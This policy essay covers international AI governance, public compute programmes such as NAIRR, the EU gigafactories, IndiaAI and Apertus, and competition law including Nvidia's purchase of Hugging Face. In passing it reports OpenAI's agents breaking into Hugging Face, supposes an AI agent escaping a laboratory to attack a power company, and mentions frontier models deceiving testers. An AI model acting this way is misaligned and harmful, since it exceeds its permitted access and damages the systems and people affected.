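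Governments can share the work of testing more easily than they can share control. Nine countries and the EU set up an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, with Australia, Kenya and Singapore among the members. In its first joint exercise, the network tested a version of Meta's Llama whose weights anyone can download. That was a sensible choice, because an institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. The network is much less useful for a closed model that only one member may see, as happened with Mythos 5.1 when no one outside the United States had it.

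Resources are uneven too. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's. Trahan's office put it at $15 million in June, which is still small. Britain has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could save them from building a complete testing team. They would still need to decide what to do with the results, and most would have only the options in the table above.

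Britain's larger plan is an agreement among the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027. ITPro lists four aims: people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of criminals.

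AISI wrote in a letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham read the letter to a committee of MPs and conceded that the world couldn't wait until the summit. By then, models could handle tasks about eight times as long, even at the slower of METR's estimated growth rates, one doubling every four months.

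The G20 works by consensus and its agreements aren't legally binding. It includes both the United States and China, but President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". A compact he would sign would probably require little more than developers already promise. A compact without American support could still coordinate what the other members demand as customers, but it would leave out the country where the most important developers are based.

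That makes agreements between Washington and Beijing unusually important, since the two governments have direct power over nearly every developer near the frontier. They agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, and Axios reported that it would come with a channel for discussing incidents. Such a channel could be useful even between rivals that don't trust each other. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would need to know quickly that this was an accident and not an attack, and Washington would have its own reasons to say so.

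Limits on training or release are harder to agree on, because each side would need to check that the other was complying. The race for chips makes agreement harder still, since American officials are trying to slow the same Chinese developers whose cooperation they would need. Even a successful agreement on strict controls might leave other countries as dependent as before, because it could still let each government decide which foreign customers got its country's models.

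Middle powers could gain some influence by bargaining as a group. Ten countries that each provide 1% of a developer's revenue could together threaten $6.5 billion a year, ten times what one could threaten alone. They could refuse to negotiate separately and write identical contract terms, so that a developer had to satisfy one set of rules instead of ten. But each country can do better by leaving the group. Britain had little reason to wait for Canada or Japan when it could lobby the White House alone and get its access back.

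Some people want a treaty organisation with the power to inspect developers. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Governments would have to agree on which training runs to cover, and each would declare its large data centres. Inspectors would check the declarations and the tests, and report violations to the other members. In his conversation with The Economist, Hassabis predicted that other countries would sign up to an American system if the United States moved first. That could produce common standards sooner than a treaty, but a country that joined would be trusting American officials with the kind of decision they made in June.

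Large data centres are hard to hide, which helps inspectors. It is much harder to tell from the outside whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need access to the operators' records, which hold trade secrets and possibly military ones. A treaty that counted only the largest training runs would also miss followers such as Moonshot, which can catch up with far less computing than the leaders used.

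Inspectors also can't make a government comply. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Other countries had four years to stop it and failed. At the current pace of AI progress, they might have only months to respond if a government expelled AI inspectors.

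## Can governments widen access by providing computing power and models themselves?

A government that can't make OpenAI share its chips can still buy its own. Vincent and colleagues proposed in 2023 that public bodies should fund, run and govern AI models that anyone can use. The service might resemble a public bank that competes with private ones, a national health service, or a network of libraries where people choose among many models and get help using them. Vincent and colleagues describe this as both an alternative and a complement to regulation, which are separate claims.

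Public AI gives people an alternative to private services, so a student can still use a chatbot if ChatGPT becomes too expensive or OpenAI withdraws it. Vincent and colleagues add that a basic public service would limit how badly a dominant company could treat its customers. But a public chatbot wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. Public AI might replace some rules about price and availability, but not rules about what private developers do in their own laboratories.

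The case for public AI as a complement is stronger. Officials who have trained and run a model know how long a safety test takes and which records a developer could easily hand over, which can help them write rules for companies. Governments also have long experience managing contractors on large scientific projects, such as the Covid-19 vaccines. The main risk is that nobody uses the resulting service. Vincent and colleagues write that public AI "has to be good, or at least competitive with private options". Even a weak service, however, could give officials experience and help researchers.

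### Four things a government can provide

Governments can provide computing time. A research team applies for hours on a public supercomputer, or rents private chips at a government-subsidised price, and uses them to train or adapt a model.

Governments can also provide datasets. India's public repository held more than 14,000 datasets and 331 models by July 2026, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Frazier's data banks would be another example.

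Some public bodies train models themselves, often because companies neglect a language. Tan and colleagues note that Sweden's GPT-SW3 began as a response to ChatGPT's poor Swedish. Spain's Alia, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, covers Spanish and four of the country's other official languages.

Finally, a public body can pay for people to use a model, and California's public universities have done this both by buying access from companies and by building their own assistants. CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that California State University has contracts with OpenAI worth roughly $56 million, which run through 2029. The University of California's previous contract cost at least $10 per user per month. Its San Diego campus built its own assistant, TritonGPT, and has helped the Berkeley and Merced campuses develop theirs.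 The state's community colleges want $21 million next year for a similar system. They have about two million students, so that is roughly $10 per student, compared with at least $120 per user per year under the University of California's previous contract. However, an adviser to the colleges told CalMatters that university-designed systems, though cheaper and more private, are less intuitive and require users to write better prompts.

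*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, with support from Open Future, sorts such projects into six levels, from least to most public, according to whether anyone can access their components, whether they serve a public purpose and whether the public controls them. Hugging Face is at the second level because a company controls it. Europe's public supercomputers are at the third. The Allen Institute's Olmo model is at the fifth because it is fully open but depends on Google's computers. Alia is at the sixth, which the white paper describes as free from commercial dependencies. That description is too generous, because the Barcelona machine uses Nvidia chips.

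### The main programmes beside OpenAI

The comparisons below use OpenAI as a benchmark. It had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $137 million a day. The chip comparisons treat every public chip as if it were as fast as an H100.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 to give researchers compute, data and models. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that the pilot has supported more than 800 projects, with more than 25 private partners, and that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead a new operations centre. Congress still hasn't made the programme permanent. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, but the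 newest related programme offers $100 million for up to 10 state and regional hubs. NSF will spend its share on coordination, technical staff and teaching, while states, universities, companies and donors pool the computing resources.

The US government also relies on gifts to provide computing power. A new company, National Compute, plans to give it $100 million in computing credits for scientific research, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, citing Politico. At $2 per chip-hour, the credits would buy 50 million chip-hours, about a fifth of Epoch's lower estimate of the number used to train Grok 4.

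CalCompute is California's proposed public cloud. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, sets up a consortium to design it and asks for a report by 1 January 2027. The law doesn't fix the cloud's size, and these provisions take effect only when the legislature funds them.

Europe's 19 "AI factories" are supercomputing centres for researchers and small companies. Some are running and others are under construction, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*. In July 2026 the European Commission also invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories". According to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026), the German research ministry describes sites with more than 100,000 AI processors each, and each must have at least three to four times as many as today's most powerful AI factories. These figures suggest that the largest AI factory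 has about 25,000 to 33,000 processors.

The gigafactories would cost over €30 billion, of which the EU and national governments would pay up to €10 billion. Private investors would build and own them, and public bodies would buy computing time. The Commission expects each site to need at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). At $1.15 to the euro and Epoch's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, seven sites would have about one gigawatt in total, roughly half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, chooses the winners in early 2027 and they meet its 18-month limit, the sites will be running by the second half of 2028. If OpenAI only doubled its power each year, it would have about 7.6 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

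India mostly rents its computing power. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private providers supply the chips and the government subsidises the price. More than 45,000 chips were available by June 2026. The mission's five-year budget is 10,372 crore rupees, about $1.15 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects by August. That averages about 39,000 chip-hours per project, enough to run 100 chips for 16 days.

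Together, the 45,000 chips could supply those 9.3 million hours in under nine days. Either the hours total leaves out large allocations, such as those for companies building national models, or the subsidised projects use little of the capacity. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) suggests the suppliers will look for customers abroad.

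Switzerland has built the best-known publicly trained model, Apertus. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training methods and the means to reconstruct its training data. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer that has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and also serves other sciences.

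Seger and colleagues' four meanings of democratisation show what each programme contributes:

| Programme | Size beside OpenAI | What it democratises |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, United States | Newest $100 million programme: about 18 hours of OpenAI's compute spending | Development, for researchers |
| CalCompute, California | No size set | Development, if the state builds it |
| EU AI factories | Largest site: under 2% of OpenAI's chips | Development, for researchers and small companies |
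| EU gigafactories | All seven: about half of OpenAI's power in 2025 | Development, and use through services that run there |
| IndiaAI Mission | 2.6% of OpenAI's chips; five-year budget equal to about eight days of its spending | Development and use, plus a small share of profits |
| Apertus, Switzerland | Its supercomputer: about 0.6% of OpenAI's chips | Development and use |
| Cal State's ChatGPT contracts | About ten hours of OpenAI's spending | Use only |

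### Who decides who gets the hours

None of these programmes does much to democratise governance. Vincent and colleagues think public AI involves the public more than regulation does, because a technical elite drafts the rules for an industry, while anyone can use a public service and see what the government is doing. They suggest public hearings, votes and learning from how citizens use the system. So far, officials and expert panels make most of the decisions, and voters influence them only indirectly.

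In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) looks for a better arrangement in the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for studying how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She found that these resources often last for centuries without private owners or a central authority if their users follow certain principles. For example, they define who belongs, let the people affected by the rules help change them, monitor use, and punish violations in proportion to their seriousness.

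Garrido-Merchán counts NAIRR and EuroHPC as examples of pooled compute, which resembles a fishery because an hour that one team uses isn't available to anyone else. Suppose 50 universities share 1,000 chips. Under Ostrom's principles, their researchers would elect the committee that sets the queue, and a team that used its hours for an unapproved project would lose some of next month's allocation before facing expulsion. NAIRR's new operations centre will collect suggestions from researchers, which gives them much less power than electing the committee would.

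A more basic problem, according to Sieker and colleagues, is that public compute programmes often lack clear rules for allocating computing hours, or any view of which projects matter most, because governments treat the number of chips as the goal. A users' committee could set those rules, but a committee of academics might favour academic projects over those of hospitals or start-ups.

### Open weights still need a host

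Tan and colleagues argue that governments still have a role even when Moonshot and others publish their model weights for free, because weights are "inert" until somebody pays for the chips to run them.

Suppose a model needs eight chips to hold its weights. At $2 per chip-hour, keeping one copy running all year costs about $140,000, even if nobody uses it. A small college can't justify that, but a hundred colleges could share a copy for $1,400 each and add more copies as demand grew.

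Besides hosting the model, a company that sells a closed model does the post-training, connects the model to tools, keeps it updated and learns from its users. When a thousand organisations run the same open model separately, each sees only its own users' questions and corrections, and nobody can combine them to improve the model. Tan and colleagues want public money for all of these stages, since governments have so far been more willing to pay for training models than for running them.

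They make four demands: public funding for the whole life of a model, access for everyone to build and adapt models as well as use them, control by institutions that answer to the public, and commitments from private companies on openness and safety. Their evidence that openness alone isn't enough includes download counts from May 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, while the non-profit models Pythia and OLMo 2 7B had 900,000 and 29,000. The figures show that users prefer models from rich companies, but not that they would prefer a public model with better funding.

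A harder objection is that commercial hosts such as Replicate and OpenRouter already rent out open models cheaply. Tan and colleagues answer that such services can disappear and licences can change. This is less worrying for open weights than for closed models, because another host can load the same files the next day. The better reasons for a public host are that it can serve people who can't pay, support languages that don't interest companies, and keep sensitive records within a public body. Tan and colleagues also admit that public hosting would benefit Meta and other companies that release open models, because lower running costs make products built on those models more valuable.

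### One open model near the frontier

California's community colleges would build their system on models made by others, as UC San Diego did. Their options include Kimi and DeepSeek from China, and Llama and Gemma from the United States. The developer of any of these models could stop publishing new weights, leaving the colleges with models that would quickly become outdated.

Sieker and colleagues mainly want to ensure that at least one fully open model always exists with capabilities close to those of the best proprietary systems. Developers of a fully open model release its code, data and documentation as well as its weights. Smaller models for particular languages or public services would then develop around this "capstone" model. To achieve this, they recommend support for open-source developers, public compute and investment in skilled people in their white paper.

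No government can afford to lead at the frontier, but the white paper asks for a model near it, which costs far less. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is more than four times the maximum public funding that Europe plans for all its gigafactories. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of the gigafactory money is committed. Even that would pay for five to eight years of research compute on the scale of MiniMax or Z.ai.

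One gigafactory would also have enough chips for a large training run. Epoch's figure for training Grok 4 is 246 million chip-hours at H100 speed, which 100,000 such processors could supply in about 100 days. But Europe plans to spread its sites over at least seven countries and split their time among many customers. A training run of this size would take up nearly all of one site for months, and the other member states would have to accept that. Proposals for an "Airbus for AI" are meant to solve this problem by pooling several countries' money and staff to build shared models.

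Chips may not be the main obstacle, though. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token (a fragment of a word). The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is slightly lower, at 5.8 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5, released four months after Apertus, scored about as well as Grok 4, while Apertus was well behind the best models of its time.

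Some of that difference comes from those four months, and more from Moonshot's methods and experienced staff. The rules the two developers followed also matter. Apertus' developers left out material from websites that had opted out, even pages collected before the opt-out. Moonshot published its weights but not its training data, so outsiders can't tell what it used. Developers of a fully open model have to disclose their sources, and it would be awkward for a public body to distil a model whose owner forbids it. A public capstone would therefore probably cost more than its Chinese equivalents for the same performance, or lag further behind.

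Sieker and colleagues weaken their case a little by also saying that public policy shouldn't compete with commercial systems or join the AI race. A model that must stay near the frontier has to keep up with the race, whatever its purpose. The two aims are compatible only if the public accepts a lag, and the white paper doesn't specify how long a lag is acceptable.

### Models that are good enough

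For many public services, a long lag behind the best models would do little harm. A city office that summarises letters, or a college that answers questions about enrolment, needs a model that handles the local language, protects people's records and costs little to run. Krikorian's estimate that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price supports this, though his employer, Mozilla, promotes open alternatives.

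India's programme mostly aims at this kind of use. By August 2026 public institutions had deployed 20 of its AI systems. Its new EKA-1 model has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, so by the same rule its pretraining took at most about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a four-hundredth of Grok 4's. EKA-1 supports more than 100 human and programming languages and can run on computers with no internet connection, which suits a defence ministry or a tax office. Financial Express reports no independent test results, so it is unclear how well the model works for such institutions.

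Such models also protect against shutdowns like the one Washington ordered in June. A British hospital that relied on Fable 5 to sort referral letters would have lost the service overnight. A model a year behind, running on the hospital's own machines, would have kept working, so the hospital might be better off with the older model even though it is less capable.

Good-enough models don't help everyone. A team defending a power grid against hackers who use the newest models needs a model nearly as capable as the attackers'. A university laboratory studying how frontier models deceive their testers can't learn much from a model too weak to attempt deception. The case for good-enough models is therefore much stronger for ordinary use than for frontier research.

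### Whether governments are good at this

Governments have a poor record with large computer projects, and critics expect public AI to be slow, open to capture and unable to attract talent. Tan and colleagues call this a valid concern, but cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope as public successes, and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as an institution that has rewarded quality and resisted capture.

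GPS and Hubble offer limited reassurance about public AI because governments built them when no company was selling anything similar, so delays didn't send users to a competitor. Public AI starts late, in a market where products improve every few months and companies pay researchers far more than a ministry could.

The record of Europe's gigafactories so far supports the critics. Officials had talked of choosing the sites by the end of 2025, but the call opened in July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. The EU moved this to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). It then moved the deadline for the larger sites to 30 December, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports. Medium-sized sites have until 4 February 2027. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner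 in charge, called the delay very regrettable but said that member states had asked for it to arrange their financing. In ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), she also said that early interest was strong, with the Commission hearing from 77 projects when it had expected four or five participants.

A company can express early interest without spending anything, however. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's interviews with people in the industry, reports doubts about whether enough customers exist. Few European companies want to train their own models. The experts it cites estimate that about 30% of current demand is for training models and 70% for running them, while the call requires an even split. The second building phase also depends on an EU budget for 2028–2034 that politicians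 haven't agreed on.

Smaller projects have done better. Apertus and TritonGPT came from institutions that already had supercomputers and engineers, and India got tens of thousands of chips into use by paying private suppliers instead of building data centres first. This fits Vincent and colleagues' point that governments are good at choosing vendors. The gigafactories are harder because several governments and companies must agree on a multibillion-euro investment before anyone knows who the customers will be.

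Governments can also choose the wrong thing to fund. Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that India shouldn't subsidise chips, because companies are making computing cheaper anyway and a chip bought today is obsolete within a few years. He would spend more on data in the country's many languages, which he says no foreign company will collect for India. The budget does heavily favour compute, with about 4,563 crore rupees against 200 crore for the datasets platform. He is only partly right about prices, because researchers who need chips this year can't wait for costs to fall. The cost of reaching a given level of capability does keep falling, but the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Antena 3 reports that large providers often prefer long contracts with the biggest laboratories.

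### Where the public money goes

Public spending may strengthen the companies it is supposed to offer an alternative to. The ChatGPT contracts in California do so directly. Sieker and colleagues warn that "sovereign AI" built on commercial computing infrastructure has the same effect, even when the facilities are in the country and presented as national.

The EU's gigafactories are the largest test of this approach. The EU has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to help the winning bidders get hardware. Fakti reports that the public share, nominally 34% of the cost, pays only for AI chips, not for buildings, staff or electricity. If so, most of the public money will pass through the European operators to American chip companies. India also relies on foreign chips.

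The operators also benefit. Open Future describes the public contribution as guaranteed demand for a private business, and quotes the tender's phrase "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". EuroHPC defends this as a way to reduce investors' risk, and without it there might be no bids. But the owners will still have the data centres when the public contracts end, and could then rent the chips to OpenAI or Google unless those contracts prevent it.

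Governments can attach conditions to the use of public compute. Sieker and colleagues suggest that users should give something back, for example by publishing the resulting model under an open licence. The subsidy would then benefit a company's competitors too. But the requirement would also put off start-ups that plan to sell what they build, and Europe can't risk losing many customers.

India has tried a different condition. The government is set to take a stake of 1% to 2% in Sarvam, a start-up that received subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million at the company's valuation of $1.5 billion. Sarvam can still sell its models as it likes, and taxpayers would gain if it succeeds. Of the programmes in the table, only this one has a clear way of sharing profits, though the sum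 is tiny compared with the mission's budget.

Neither condition affects what the chips cost. A public buyer whose whole fleet is under 3% of the size of OpenAI's has little bargaining power with Nvidia, which has other customers waiting.

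## Can competition law loosen the hold of a few companies?

A court or a competition authority can sometimes change how a dominant company sells, what it may buy and which businesses it may run together, whereas a public buyer with a small fleet of chips can't make Nvidia lower its prices. Competition law concerns companies' power over their customers, suppliers and rivals, while provenance rules concern what goes into a model and evaluation rules concern what the model can do. Competition law affects the scarce inputs more directly because it applies to the companies that sell chips and rent out computing time.

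Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids price-fixing between rivals, unfair methods of shutting out competitors, and mergers that would substantially reduce competition. It allows a company to be large, or to win a monopoly with a better product. Authorities usually act after a company has misbehaved or announced a deal. Governments can also set rules for a whole industry in advance, as they have long done for railways and telephone networks.

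### Three rules for companies that compete with their customers

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) prefer rules set in advance. They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They worry most about companies that operate in several layers, because these often compete with their own customers.

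Suppose a start-up sells software that drafts contracts. It rents computers from Microsoft, which sells its own AI assistant inside Word. Microsoft could charge the start-up more than it charges its own Word team, give that team new features first, or copy the start-up's idea.

A structural separation would stop Microsoft from running both a cloud business and a model business. The American precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railways from carrying most goods from companies in which they held a stake, so they had no reason to favour their own shipments. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from the layers above it. Officials could easily check whether a cloud company had complied by seeing whether it still owned a model business. The drawback is that engineers who design chips, data centres and models together may achieve things that separate companies can't.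 The professors accept that this might justify leaving chips and cloud computing in one company.

A non-discrimination rule would let Microsoft keep both businesses but make it offer everyone the same prices and terms. The same rule could apply to chipmakers during a shortage, or to developers that sell access to closed models. Sometimes the regulator would also have to set the price, because a uniform price can still favour the seller's own laboratory. If Google's cloud charged every customer $10 per chip-hour, including Google's own laboratory, the laboratory's payments would stay within Google. The main weakness is enforcement, since favouritism can be subtle and a start-up may be afraid to report the company it depends on.

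Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to switch suppliers. Telephone companies had to connect their networks and let customers keep their numbers when they changed companies. In AI, regulators could require cloud companies to make their systems compatible and developers to accept requests in a common format, so that an application built on an OpenAI model could switch to Google's without much rewriting.

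Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest compulsory federated learning, in which several companies train copies of one model on their own user data and share only the changes to the weights. That would spread the benefit of private data, but competitors would have to agree on a model, and the shared changes can reveal information about the data used in training.

Merger control isn't on their list, though they describe how dominant companies buy possible rivals early. Under merger control, a competition authority reviews a deal, usually before the companies complete it, and can block it or attach conditions. Such a review can stop a new bottleneck from forming, but it does nothing about a company that grew large without buying other companies.

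### Why a start-up would struggle in an American court

The start-up in the example could sue, but Narechania and Sitaraman explain why it would probably lose. If Microsoft sold its assistant below cost to drive the start-up out of the market, the start-up would have to show that Microsoft was likely to recover its losses later. If Microsoft charged high prices for computing and low prices for its own assistant, a 2009 Supreme Court ruling would weaken the start-up's case. Internet providers had complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices for its lines while selling its own competing service cheaply. The court held that AT&T had no duty to deal with them, so it had no duty to offer terms that let them compete.

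The start-up might also argue that Microsoft's cloud is an "essential facility". It would have to show that a monopolist controls the cloud, that nobody could reasonably build a substitute, that Microsoft refused access, and that Microsoft could have granted it. Amazon and Google sell similar services, so the claim would probably fail on the first two points. The Supreme Court has also never fully accepted the doctrine. European law is more favourable to the start-up because it can treat a squeeze like AT&T's as an abuse of dominance.

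### Open access to data, computing and models

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, argues in Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) that today's largest technology companies grew because anyone could offer a service online, and then closed the platforms they had built. He wants to keep AI open at three points.

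He proposes shared access to data and a right for users to move their data between services. Three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud capacity, and he warns about preferential access, long contracts, opaque prices and bundled products in that market. He cites research that closed models account for about 80% of use and 96% of revenue, although open models are often cheaper and increasingly comparable. The difficulty of switching is part of the reason. When OpenAI changed how software connected to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations.

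Wheeler cares more about who can build useful applications than about how many companies train frontier models. Non-discriminatory access could help a hospital or a small software company even if the same five developers kept their lead. But his article, adapted from a speech, is mostly a set of principles, and he doesn't say which agency would set the terms of access or what would happen to a company that broke them.

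Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, is more specific. Jack Corrigan wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. He adds a fourth bottleneck, distribution, meaning the app stores, phones and office software through which people find AI products. His proposals include:

- compatible cloud systems and a ban on "egress fees", which cloud companies charge customers for moving data out;
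- antitrust action to separate the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the rest of those companies;
- data portability, and public money for open models and for models that need less computing;
- a ban on platforms favouring their own AI products.

Lower fees for moving data would help some customers much more than others. If a cloud company charges $50 per terabyte to move data out, a start-up with 1,000 terabytes would pay $50,000 to leave. That could matter to a small software company, but it is well under 1% of the estimated $13 million cost of Kimi K2.5's final training run. For a model developer, rewriting software for another company's chips is probably a bigger obstacle.

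Corrigan doubts that governments should try to create new private cloud companies, since cloud computing may be a natural monopoly and the market could consolidate again. But he notes that newer providers such as CoreWeave, and a revived Oracle, suggest entry is possible. He concedes that too much competition can reduce innovation, because companies with thin profits have less to spend on research and expect rivals to copy what they invent.

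All three authors doubt that open models alone will fix the market. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that open models still need chips and cloud computing from the same few companies. In 2024, they predicted that open models might quickly fall behind closed ones. The gap was about four months in 2026, which is evidence against that prediction but not against their point about chips and cloud computing. They also argue that openness can benefit a dominant company. Meta, for example, gave away PyTorch, a widely used tool for building models, and can now easily use what others build with it.

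### Partnerships that fall short of a merger

In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a staff study of three partnerships. By then, publicly reported investments were $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic, and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. The investors received shares and, in some cases, part of the developer's revenue, rights to be consulted and some exclusive rights. The developers had to spend a large part of the money on the investor's cloud.

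The FTC's staff use the term "circular spending" for deals in which a cloud company invests in an AI developer that must spend part of the money on the company's services. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on computing services that cost the company $1.8 billion to provide. The cloud company gets $4 billion worth of shares for a net cost of $2.8 billion. An investor without a cloud business would have to pay the full $4 billion.

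The staff identified three risks. A cloud company might withhold computing power from developers that compete with its partner. The partner might find it hard to switch to another cloud provider. And the cloud company might use what it learns about its partner's models, finances and customers to build competing products.

The study explicitly makes no judgement about whether the deals were legal. *FTC Report On AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (Mackowski, Wise and Liberatore, 2025) describes how Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted to release the study but objected to its list of risks. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* goes further and calls the study a "nothing-burger", which is unfair because the study wasn't meant to reach a legal finding. But later events have weakened the concern about switching. Anthropic took money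 from both Amazon and Google, and now also rents data centres from SpaceX.

The partnerships may also have increased competition. Anthropic might not have reached the frontier without billions of dollars from cloud companies, and few other investors could have supplied as much computing power. A ban on such deals could leave OpenAI and Google with one fewer competitor.

British regulators found that merger law applied poorly to AI partnerships. According to Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It closed its reviews of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024, and of Microsoft's with OpenAI in March 2025, without opening a full merger investigation. It concluded that Microsoft had had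 influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control since then. Merger law applies to changes of control, so an investor that builds up influence in small steps may never trigger a full review.

Newer laws on digital markets let regulators act even when there is no merger. In Britain, the CMA can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then set rules for its conduct. In July 2025, an inquiry into cloud services recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft this status. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", including a ban on ranking their own products above competitors'. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should count as gatekeepers, and aimed to finish within about a year. The act, as passed in 2022, covers cloud computing and virtual assistants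 but doesn't list AI models as a separate service.

These laws come close to what Narechania and Sitaraman want, because they let regulators set duties in advance instead of proving an antitrust case against each harmful practice. The United States has no equivalent. Members of Congress have introduced several bills against self-preferencing, but as of May 2025 none had passed.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

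On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The site holds more than three million open-weight models, and more than 18 million developers and 200,000 companies use it, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). The deal would combine the main seller of AI chips with the main public source of models that run on them.

| Market | Nvidia | Hugging Face |
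|---|---|---|
| AI chips | The largest seller | Sells none, but chipmakers use the site to test and tune their products |
| Sharing models and data | Publishes its own open models | Runs the leading site |
| Paid hosting of models | Reportedly scaled back its cloud business in 2025 | Hosts models for developers, on Nvidia chips |

The companies compete directly only in paid hosting, and apparently not very much. The usual measure of concentration wouldn't change in the chip market, because Hugging Face has no share of it. The possible harm is vertical, meaning that a company in one layer could use its position to hurt competitors in another.

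Suppose AMD, Nvidia's nearest rival in chips of this kind, releases a new chip. Developers will buy it only if popular models run well on it, and many developers get those models from Hugging Face. As Hugging Face's owner, Nvidia could make sure new models run fastest on Nvidia chips, or could display its own products more prominently. It might also see how rivals' chips perform in tests before the rivals' customers do.

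A regulator would ask whether Nvidia could favour its own chips on Hugging Face and whether it would profit from doing so. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this drove away users worth $100 million a year to Hugging Face but moved 1% of a $200 billion chip market to Nvidia. At a 50% profit margin, Nvidia would gain $1 billion and lose $100 million. A company can therefore profit from damaging a small site if that protects a much larger business.

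The case for the deal is also strong. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that the site will support every model builder and many kinds of chips, and that nobody will need Nvidia hardware to use it. Developers can copy open models to another site, so obvious favouritism could drive them away. Fortune (2026) points out that a strong supply of open models gives customers more alternatives to the closed laboratories and keeps more of the market on Nvidia's chips. If so, the deal could increase competition between models while reducing it between chips, and a regulator would have to decide whether the gain makes up for the loss.

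In *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, MLex expects Nvidia's promise of neutrality to become the central issue in the reviews. An authority could make the promise binding by requiring Hugging Face to support competing chips on equal terms and to keep competitors' test results from Nvidia's chip designers, and by appointing an outside monitor.

Checking this would be difficult. Suppose engineers get a new model running on Nvidia chips by release day but on AMD chips only five weeks later. That could be favouritism, or AMD might have supplied its test machines late. The monitor would need to see work schedules and messages to tell which. Blocking the deal would avoid the problem. So would giving an independent foundation control of the software that adapts models to different chips.

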